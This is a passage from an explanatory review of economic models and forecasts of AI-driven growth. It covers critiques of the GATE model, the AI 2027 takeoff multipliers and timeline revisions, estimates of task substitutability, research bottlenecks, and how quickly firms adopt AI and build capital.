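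Golub is more worried about σ staying fixed. An AI that does routine work for experienced employees makes them more valuable, but a better one might supervise or replace them. This shift could change the model's main conclusions. The paper lists this as a limitation. Benzell and Fradkin add that a single σ makes every pair of tasks equally hard to substitute, so trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. They recommend a low σ because they expect the few tasks that are hardest to replace to hold back the economy.

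Golub also asks for a clearer explanation of why larger AI models need less computing power for difficult tasks, even though companies usually charge the most for them. A larger model may solve a problem in fewer steps, although each step takes more computing power. GATE assumes something like this but does not model it in detail.

Despite these objections, Golub thinks the paper could appear in a leading economics journal. As far as Golub knows, its distinction between hardware and software progress is new in economics. Benzell and Fradkin consider the model a poor forecasting tool but still useful, because technologists have now written down their assumptions in a form that economists can criticise.

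### Why some AI researchers find it too slow

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and had the opposite complaint. Even GATE's preset for the 95th-percentile scenario, near the fast end of the range, was much slower than the transition Greenblatt considers most likely. Greenblatt thinks the model effectively leaves out AI that is much faster or better at research than people. Such AI might speed up software research or find ways to build chip factories more quickly.

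The equations support this criticism. Research progress in GATE depends on how much money the economy spends on research, and digital workers do not enter the formula. The model therefore leaves out the central mechanism in most arguments for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI company speeds up its own research by running more copies of its best AI. Even a hundredfold increase in spending makes progress less than twice as fast, because λ is 0.14.

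Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE does not allow an intelligence explosion as usually described, in which software improves rapidly while the rest of the economy barely changes. In the model, software efficiency can rise by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 percent. They argue that criticism from both sides is a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either. That is fair advice, but it does not mean the errors cancel out. The missing robots and the missing AI researchers affect different parts of the model, and we can't infer the size of one error from the other.

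### Results close to full automation

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions both when AI is close to automating every task and after it has done so. In the model, the main reason to train a larger AI is to automate more tasks, so training stops completely once none are left. In reality, people would probably still want AI that could do things no person can.

GATE's calculations can also go wrong before then. The model finds the planner's best choices by repeatedly adjusting a trial solution, and with unusual settings it can end up with a poor one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after the launch, says the model has more than forty parameters and that its optional features can make it especially unstable.

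These warnings weaken one of Potlogea and Ho's main results. With all three optional features turned on, growth exceeds 30 percent only around full automation, where the model is least trustworthy. The result of 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation is more reliable, although it depends on how quickly AI reaches that point.

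## Scenarios built from capability milestones

GATE models the timeline of AI development and the economy together. AI forecasters who expect a fast transition usually leave the economy out of their calculations. They estimate when AI will reach certain capabilities and how much each capability will speed up AI research, and then describe the economic consequences in a narrative.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research in 2027. The story has two endings, a slowdown and a race, and in the race ending OpenBrain's AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by December 2027. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Both can be true because the later years can each be less likely than 2027 and still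 together hold more than half of the total probability.

A more detailed story is also less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being right. Co-author Eli Lifland discusses this trade-off between detail and likelihood in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

### From task length to a superhuman coder

The first milestone is a **superhuman coder**, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One method in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when it will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete.

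Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, and automating all coding requires it to do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, must then double 7.4 times. At the recent pace of 131 days per doubling, this takes 2.7 years. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes 1.9 years, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 years. Forecasters disagree about whether the doublings are getting faster and how long the tasks must be, so they can reach very different dates from the same data.

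### How a century of research becomes ten months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and ask how long superintelligence would take from there. They assume no growth in the computing power used for training, so all the progress comes from better software. For each stage along the way, they estimate how many years people would need without AI's help. They also estimate a **research multiplier**, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help.

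| Milestone | Median date (80 percent range) | Research multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 |
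| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The multiplier rises during each stage as the AI improves. If it rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, from m₁ at the start of a stage to m₂ at the end, the stage takes

calendar time = human-only years × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

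For the first stage, that is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.4 years. The second takes 0.3 years and the third 0.16. Together, the three stages compress 118 years of human research into about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives similar medians for the separate stages and about a year for all three.

The result is only as reliable as the multipliers. If all four were a fifth as large, the ten months would become a little over four years. The human-only times are just as uncertain, with an 80 percent range of 2.4 years to a million years for the last stage.

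### Where the multipliers come from

The 19 years follow from an assumption about diminishing returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that reaching an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching its best researcher takes 5 more. Total research then grows from 10 to 15 years' worth, a factor of 1.5. They define the next jump as twice as large, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, or 19 more. If the first jump took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

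The estimated speedup from the superhuman coder comes from multiplying guesses about how automated programming would help research. For example, concentrating computing power on the most promising project might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and catching bugs before an experiment runs might do so by a factor of 1.2 to 2. The product is 5.8, lowered to 5 for the final estimate.

The same method gives a 417-fold speedup in progress for the superhuman researcher. They reject this figure because it feels too high, and use surveys instead. They estimate that progress would be 7 times as fast if everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast with the same computers. Adding 30 times as many workers triples this, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. Because the AI copies would share the same blind spots, they then roughly halve the result,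 to 26.

Some of these figures rest on very few answers. The factor of 2.5 comes from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A second estimate of 24 starts from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The five were asked directly how much faster overall progress would be with 30 copies of every employee working at 30 times the speed, and their answers averaged about 5. But their estimates for the separate causes of the speed-up multiply to 14. Multiplying separate guesses therefore seems to exaggerate the total, which is a reason to doubt the superhuman coder's multiplier as well.

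**Research taste**, the ability to choose which experiments to run, matters more once AI writes the code, because computing power for experiments is scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI could eventually be at least a thousand times better at this than the best people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

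That is strong evidence against the view that only people have research taste, but it does not yet imply a large multiplier. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, researchers thought ten times as much computing power would make their work 1.2 to 2 times as fast. By that estimate, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would speed up research by 7 to 28 percent. The gain would be larger in a company where AI already does the coding, because experiments then account for more of the delay.

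### What the story assumes about the economy

These multipliers apply to AI research, not to the production of food or houses. Yet in the scenario, AI automates most of the economy by about 2029, according to co-author Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. Superintelligent software leads to that outcome only under several further assumptions.

| Assumption | Support |
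|---|---|
| AI makes software research many times faster | argued, from small surveys and judgement |
| Investors fund the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for one company by 2027 | projected in a separate forecast of computing power, without a model of saving or profits |
| AI directs the rapid construction of factories and robots | part of the story, but absent from the takeoff calculation |
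| Firms adopt the new AI almost as soon as it exists | mostly stated |
| Governments allow this, partly through special economic zones | part of the story |

The ten months from superhuman coder to superintelligence are less than half the time it takes to build a new chip factory in GATE, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software. But an economy full of robots also needs mines, machine tools and power lines, and the calculation includes no estimate of how quickly even a superintelligent AI could get them built.

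The forecasters have since used judgement to account for the physical economy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that Lifland shortens the model's transition to account for automated chip research, chip production and general economic automation. Brendan Halstead caps its length at two, five or ten years in some simulations, and in a quarter of them sets a minimum of six months for delays that the model may have missed. The forecasters also state that their forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they set regulation aside without predicting that it will be absent.

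### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, first moved its dates back. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The model also introduced a milestone called the **automated coder**, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

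AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo also lowered the required task length from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, the shorter requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months.

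In August 2026 the group adopted a method that extrapolates **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and so avoids the question of task length. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, meaning that AI added 100 percent to programmers' speed. He expected this added speed to double every five months and set the automated coder milestone at an uplift of 20. The added speed would then have to grow 19-fold, from 100 to 1,900 percent, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. With a current uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date would be in 2030.

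Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group says it may have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. The August model also includes the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm takes effect, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. Including this delay makes a very fast transition less likely.

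Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. By August, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 70 to 90 percent. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had barely moved. But most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it most.

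The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

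Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, the median was February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of such a speedup below 4 percent. The February date therefore comes from a small set of runs in a model that had just made a large error, and the group has not settled what went wrong. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

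### What other forecasters expect

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the shift towards earlier dates is justified but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. The economic researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

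*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports other dates from a survey of computer scientists and from the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
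| Patel, November 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | first general AI system | median 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
| Computer scientists, 2023 | machines outperform people at all cognitive and physical tasks | 50% by 2047 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. An AI could be an excellent researcher and still be unable to install a boiler, so the same person could expect the first milestone in 2027 and the last in the 2040s. The survey is also old for a field in which the Metaculus median moved from 2062 to 2032 in about six years. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about more than definitions. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The group's lowest estimate for a similar level of AI is 35 percent, with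 a deadline one year earlier.

### Whether GDP would show a fast transition

Kokotajlo rejected economic growth as a measure of AI progress long before *AI 2027*. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo argued that the date after which people can no longer change how things turn out is more important, and that it could come before growth accelerates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has also suggested that growth could look ordinary until the end.

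The way statisticians measure research supports their argument. US national accounts value research that a company does for its own use at cost. If AI made OpenBrain's research 25 times as productive on the same budget, measured GDP would not rise until the results changed what the company or its customers produced. In the ten months from superhuman coder to superintelligence, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would expand by 1.7 percent, which would not look unusual.

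Economists can accept that GDP is a poor warning of danger and still defend it as a reasonable test of claims about production. Jones warns that a catastrophic attack could come before AI has much effect on output. In a weak-links model, low growth after a leap in capability means that the extra research has not yet made the scarce things, such as housing or nursing care, much more plentiful, not that growth has been mismeasured.

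*AI 2027* predicts both AI capabilities and their economic effects. Economic growth of 2 percent in 2027 would be weak evidence against its prediction that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive that year. If growth stayed at 2 percent through 2029, that would be strong evidence against its prediction that AI will have automated most of the economy by then.

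## Will essential work remain with people?

Slow and fast forecasts first differ on the work that AI cannot yet do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines how much this work limits output. How long the limit lasts depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do it.

### What the estimates of σ measure

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, Korinek and Suh at 0.5, and Epoch AI at 0.61. The evidence for such values comes from studies of other kinds of substitution.

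The closest evidence on different kinds of work comes from Danish firms between 1995 and 2015. When the relative wages of production workers, technical staff and other employees changed, firms adjusted their mix of workers only a little. The implied elasticity is 0.49, so a 10 percent rise in one group's relative pay reduced its relative employment by about 5 percent.

Most other studies estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimates it at about 0.5 using data on 61 US industries. Young also cites a survey of 3,186 estimates, three-quarters of which are below one. Young reports a corrected average of about 0.5 from this survey, while Jones and Tonetti cite the same survey for a figure of 0.3. Either figure is an upper limit on σ, because capital and labour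 as a whole replace each other more easily than tasks do.

Some estimates are above one. Oberfield and Raval cite 1.25 from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty, and note that neither allows for technology that favours capital or labour.

In Young's US data, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology favoured neither capital nor labour, the elasticity is about 1.9 (1.7 ÷ 0.9). But an elasticity of 0.5 fits the same figures if labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Prices and quantities alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and materials are unrelated to each other, and concedes that believing the exact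 estimates requires "restrictive articles of faith".

According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett used the pandemic's sudden shift to remote work to judge how easily remote tasks can replace in-person ones, and considered elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 10. About 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely. If AI made the remote workforce a thousand times as large, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold with 0.5. The higher value is hard to defend. Lockdowns showed that many people could do the *same* task from home, which is weak evidence about whether more accounting can make up for less cooking.

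| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of occupations within a firm | 0.49 | Danish firms, 1995–2015 |
| Capital and labour | about 0.5 | Young, US industries, 1987–2021 |
| Capital and labour | 1.25 | Karabarbounis and Neiman, capital prices across countries |
| Capital and labour | 1.3 to 1.6 | Piketty |
| Remote and in-person tasks | 0.5 or 10 | Barnett, remote work in the pandemic |

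None of these studies observes tasks that AI performs. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and capital includes buildings and lorries as well as software. The data also come from firms' responses to gradual changes in wages and prices, whereas in the models σ applies to work that becomes a thousand times as abundant. The evidence makes a σ below one likely, but gives much less reason to choose 0.3 over 0.6.

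### How fast automation must be

The uncertainty about σ matters enormously while people still do some essential tasks. Workers who lose one task can move to those that remain, so the ceiling on output rises as the human share of tasks shrinks. If the workers are equally good at every task and machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, the ceiling is proportional to

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

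The table shows how many times higher than today's the ceiling would be.

| Human tasks left, compared with today | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| A tenth | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A hundredth | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| None | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In the last row, output depends on the number and quality of machines, and people no longer limit it at any value of σ. σ still determines how much a shortage of energy, or a task that machines do slowly, would hold back everything else, so Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, slightly overstates the case when he concludes that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But an economy can build more power stations and machines much faster than it can raise more people.

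Bottlenecks and automation are therefore in a race, which Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can win. The CES formula shows what speed is sufficient:

x ≥ (1 − σ) × (growth of machine work − growth of human work)

Here x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Machine work grows when the economy builds more machines or improves them. If the condition holds, human tasks never constrain output more than they do now, and output can grow as fast as machine work. Growth is then explosive if the machines' feedback loop would make it explosive under full automation.

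If machine work grows 20 percentage points a year faster than human work, the condition requires machines to take over at least 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year when σ is 0.5, and at least 14 percent when σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in US private business since 1950 has been 1.7 percent, so automation would have to be six to eight times as fast as in the past. If machine work accelerates, automation must accelerate too. A fixed set of tasks that machines can never do, however small, would eventually violate the condition.

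In a competitive economy with this production function, automation keeps pace with the growth of machine work as long as workers' share of income does not rise. Workers' share of US private business income has fallen somewhat since 1950, so automation has slightly more than kept pace. Economic growth stayed steady because the growth of machine work was not speeding up.

### Bottlenecks inside research

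Whether machine work accelerates depends largely on research, which has essential tasks of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-links idea to a laboratory with a fixed budget. (Benjamin Jones, of the Kellogg School of Management, is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti, though the two have written about AI together.)

About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. Benjamin Jones assumes that all of that third pays for machines, and asks what would happen if they became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. With σ at 0.5, research would be 2.25 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's formula gave only 1.5 times for the same share and σ, because it keeps the amount of human work fixed. The gain is larger here because a laboratory can hire more researchers with the money it saves on machines. If every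 laboratory tried this at once, wages would rise and the gain would be smaller.

AI cannot replace all of a laboratory's equipment, such as microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. Even infinitely good AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast if it could do just half of the non-labour tasks.

Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Infinitely productive machines could speed up research at most 4-fold if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, 9-fold if they took over half and 225-fold if they took over 90 percent. A tenfold acceleration, which Benjamin Jones uses as the definition of transformative AI, therefore requires automating slightly more than half of human research tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity machines need falls quickly as they take over more tasks. If they take over 60 percent of the human tasks, they must become about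 100 times as productive to speed up research tenfold, but if they take over 80 percent, 10 times is enough.

The value of 0.5 is the estimate for the median field in Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Tasks appear to be complements in all of them. But the study measures how researchers' contributions combine, so it does not observe machines either. Computing provides some further evidence, because the calculations economists use have sped up far more than economics has.

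The results should differ greatly between fields, because pure mathematics and software consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development requires experiments on cells, animals and people. AI did 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026. In Benjamin Jones's example, that share would speed up work at most fourfold, and METR's estimate of a doubling is within this limit. The comparison is loose because the example describes an average laboratory rather than an AI company.

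Benjamin Jones adds that the economy has a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and the fields that progress slowly then hold back the economy. A sharp acceleration in software research would raise total output less than the same acceleration across medicine, energy and construction.

### Is past automation the right guide?

Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast depends on automation continuing at roughly its historical pace. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

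In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey suggests that companies instead have a strong incentive to direct research at bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar process in which machines learn from the data they collect in use. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows to the tasks with little data. Machines then collect more data there, and automation keeps spreading, provided that the returns to extra data do not diminish too quickly. A low σ thus makes bottlenecks more harmful but also more profitable to remove.

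Coey also questions whether past data can show how research will work in future. AI may make new ideas easier to reach by helping scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, and it may help them choose better experiments. The model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development more than it speeds up everything else. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI.

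Coey also suggests that people and AI may do the bottleneck tasks together, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model machines either do a task alone or play no part in it. This change would matter most for their lowest forecast, in which growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their tasks. If AI tools raised that rate to 3 percent, long-run growth would also rise to 3 percent a year, even with no further automation. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

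McCluskey's more fundamental objection is that AI changed around a decade ago from systems built for a single task to systems that can apply what they learn to new ones. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of this change. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation on Charles Jones's slides.

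Computers are already general-purpose machines, but they took over office work slowly because people had to write software for each task. A machine that learns a task from examples or instructions removes much of that delay, so the critics are right that the average automation rate since 1950 is a poor forecast of how quickly such a machine would automate work. That does not establish how much faster the new rate will be. McCluskey relies on the growth of METR's time horizon, which measures tasks done on a computer, and assumes that physical tasks will follow a similar pattern.

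The history can also be read in other ways. In Young's best-fitting model, shifts that look like task reallocation account for a sixth of productivity growth, or at most a third, but in the second-best-fitting model they can account for all of it.

### Physical work

Most evidence on robots and work concerns industrial robots. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, finds that they replace workers in US production occupations more easily than other kinds of capital do. A 10 percent fall in the cost of using robots is associated with a 1.2 percent fall in wages in production and transport occupations. This substitution happens within tasks, so it is consistent with a low σ between tasks.

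Danish firms' sales rose by about 20 percent around the time they adopted robots. Their demand for production workers fell by about 20 percent, while demand for engineers and other technical staff rose by about 30 percent. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) finds a similar division in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020. Workers whose tasks robots could do had lower earnings and employment, while their colleagues gained. About half of these effects reflect differences between workers, since the firms that adopted robots were already hiring people with higher earning potential.

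Weak-link models predict this pattern, because a welding robot makes the engineer who keeps it running more valuable. But the robot could not learn the engineer's job. The studies are therefore good evidence about specialised machines but weak evidence about machines that could do both jobs.

McCluskey thinks such machines are close, arguing that robots' software can already learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. McCluskey cites two research projects on dexterity, ALOHA Unleashed and π0. These are better evidence that robots can learn delicate movements than that robots will soon do them reliably and cheaply in millions of different buildings.

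*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues the opposite, that physical work could remain a bottleneck even with unlimited computing power. This result holds only if automating at least one essential physical task takes infinite computation, which is a very strong assumption, since the human brain controls a body with a finite amount. The paper's other case, in which computing power is limited, is more plausible. People would then keep a physical job if automating it took a large but finite amount of computation, but only until computing became cheap enough. Physical work is therefore a reason to expect delay rather than a permanent limit.

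### Judgement and human company

Defenders of weak links also point to human judgement. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet Charles Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over their whole job.

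The case of radiologists shows that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task, but not that its other tasks are safe from automation. Charles Jones gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of what people must still do. But in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, AI was already more efficient than human experts at choosing what to test in AI research. Judgement seems to be a weak link that AI can learn to handle, at least where it can find out whether it chose well.

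Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. The building's owner only needs the wiring to work and would probably accept a robot. Sports spectators, however, pay partly to see human effort, so a faster machine would not replace the athlete.

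McCluskey expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, but accepts that care or sport might be exceptions. Neither is needed to build chips, robots or power stations, but both count towards GDP, and their share of it would grow if everything else became cheap. If people spent most of their income on care, teaching and performances by other people, measured growth would slow towards the rate at which those services improve, even if robot factories kept multiplying. McCluskey could then be right about physical production while Jones and Tonetti are right about GDP.

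## How quickly capability becomes output

An AI that can do a job adds nothing to output until someone uses it. Firms have to adopt it and reorganise around it, suppliers have to build the chips, power stations and machines it needs, and the law has to allow its use. Depending on how long this takes, the same AI could produce a boom or decades of slightly higher growth.

### Adoption by firms

Economists usually describe adoption with an S-shaped curve, in which a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

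share using the technology = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year when the share reaches half its ceiling, and k sets the speed. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year, and the share takes 4.4 ÷ k years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

The economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid corn in a 1957 study. In Iowa, the share of corn planted with hybrid seed rose from 10 to 90 percent in about four years. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later, partly because seed companies first had to breed varieties that suited the region. Griliches found that hybrids spread faster where they were more profitable, so a very profitable technology can spread quickly.

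Electricity took much longer. The economic historian Paul David reported in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. If adoption followed an S-curve, going from 10 to 90 percent would have taken about 30 years. AI Frontiers puts the whole process at 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though newer technologies spread faster.

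The longest regular record of businesses' AI use comes from a US Census Bureau survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. By this broader measure, use grew from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Under both measures, the ratio of users to non-users grew by roughly 65 percent a year. At that pace, half of US businesses would use AI by early 2029.

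The next table shows how much the speed of adoption matters for growth. It assumes that output rises in step with adoption and that AI could eventually raise output by 50 percent, which is about what the weak-links formula gives for unlimited cognitive work once displaced workers have changed jobs.

| Speed of adoption | Years from 10 to 90 percent | Largest addition to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
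| Electric motors in US factories | about 30 | 1.5 points |
| AI in US businesses, 2023–26 | about 9 | 5 points |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | about 4 | 11 points |

The total gain is the same in every row, and slower adoption only spreads it over more years. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues imply that adoption takes 19, 9 or 6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so even their fastest path is slower than the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa.

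### Chips, power and machines

In the simplest growth models, an economy can turn its savings into any amount of new equipment at the usual price. Economists limit this in two main ways.

Korinek and colleagues use a supply curve for capital:

percentage rise in capital = ε × percentage rise in the rental rate

The rental rate is the cost of using a machine for a year. Without AI, it is 11.5 percent of the machine's price, of which 5 points cover wear and 6.5 go to the owner. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the amount of capital responds to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, so capital rises by about 26 percent if owners' returns go up by one percentage point. They chose half of a long-run estimate because people take decades to build up savings. The response is still larger than ordinary saving would produce in five years, because investors around the world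 finance computing power and companies can build it in a year or two.

The table shows how ε affects GDP and wages in their most extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Both are compared with the path without AI.

| ε | GDP in 2030 | Average wage in 2030 | Owners' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% higher | 9% lower | 10.3% |
| 3 | 32% higher | 10% higher | 8.3% |
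| 6 | 37% higher | 18% higher | 7.5% |
| No limit | 43% higher | 30% higher | 6.5% |

Scarce capital halves the gain in GDP, but it turns a large wage increase into a wage cut. AI that takes over people's work needs machines to run on. If machines are scarce, their owners can charge more for them, and workers have less equipment to use.

This supply curve makes a large amount of capital expensive whether the economy builds it in one year or ten. Adjustment costs, which *GATE* uses for chips, instead make building quickly expensive. If the extra cost grows with the square of the building speed, which is less steep than *GATE* assumes, doing three years of construction in one year triples the total extra cost (3² compared with 1² + 1² + 1²). Adjustment costs are the better choice for modeling a fast transition, where the main problem is how quickly suppliers can expand. A supply curve is simpler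 and shows more directly how the gains divide between workers and owners.

Investment in AI has grown quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, about 1 percent of world output. In the United States, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference of 2.1 percent of GDP. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs relative to the industry's trend, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. These figures are evidence that suppliers can expand computing power quickly, but provide little evidence about whether they can do the same for robots or factories, which an economy would need to automate physical work. Korinek and colleagues treat all capital as one good, so their model cannot distinguish a data centre that takes a year to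 build from a power line that takes ten.

### Laws and professional rules

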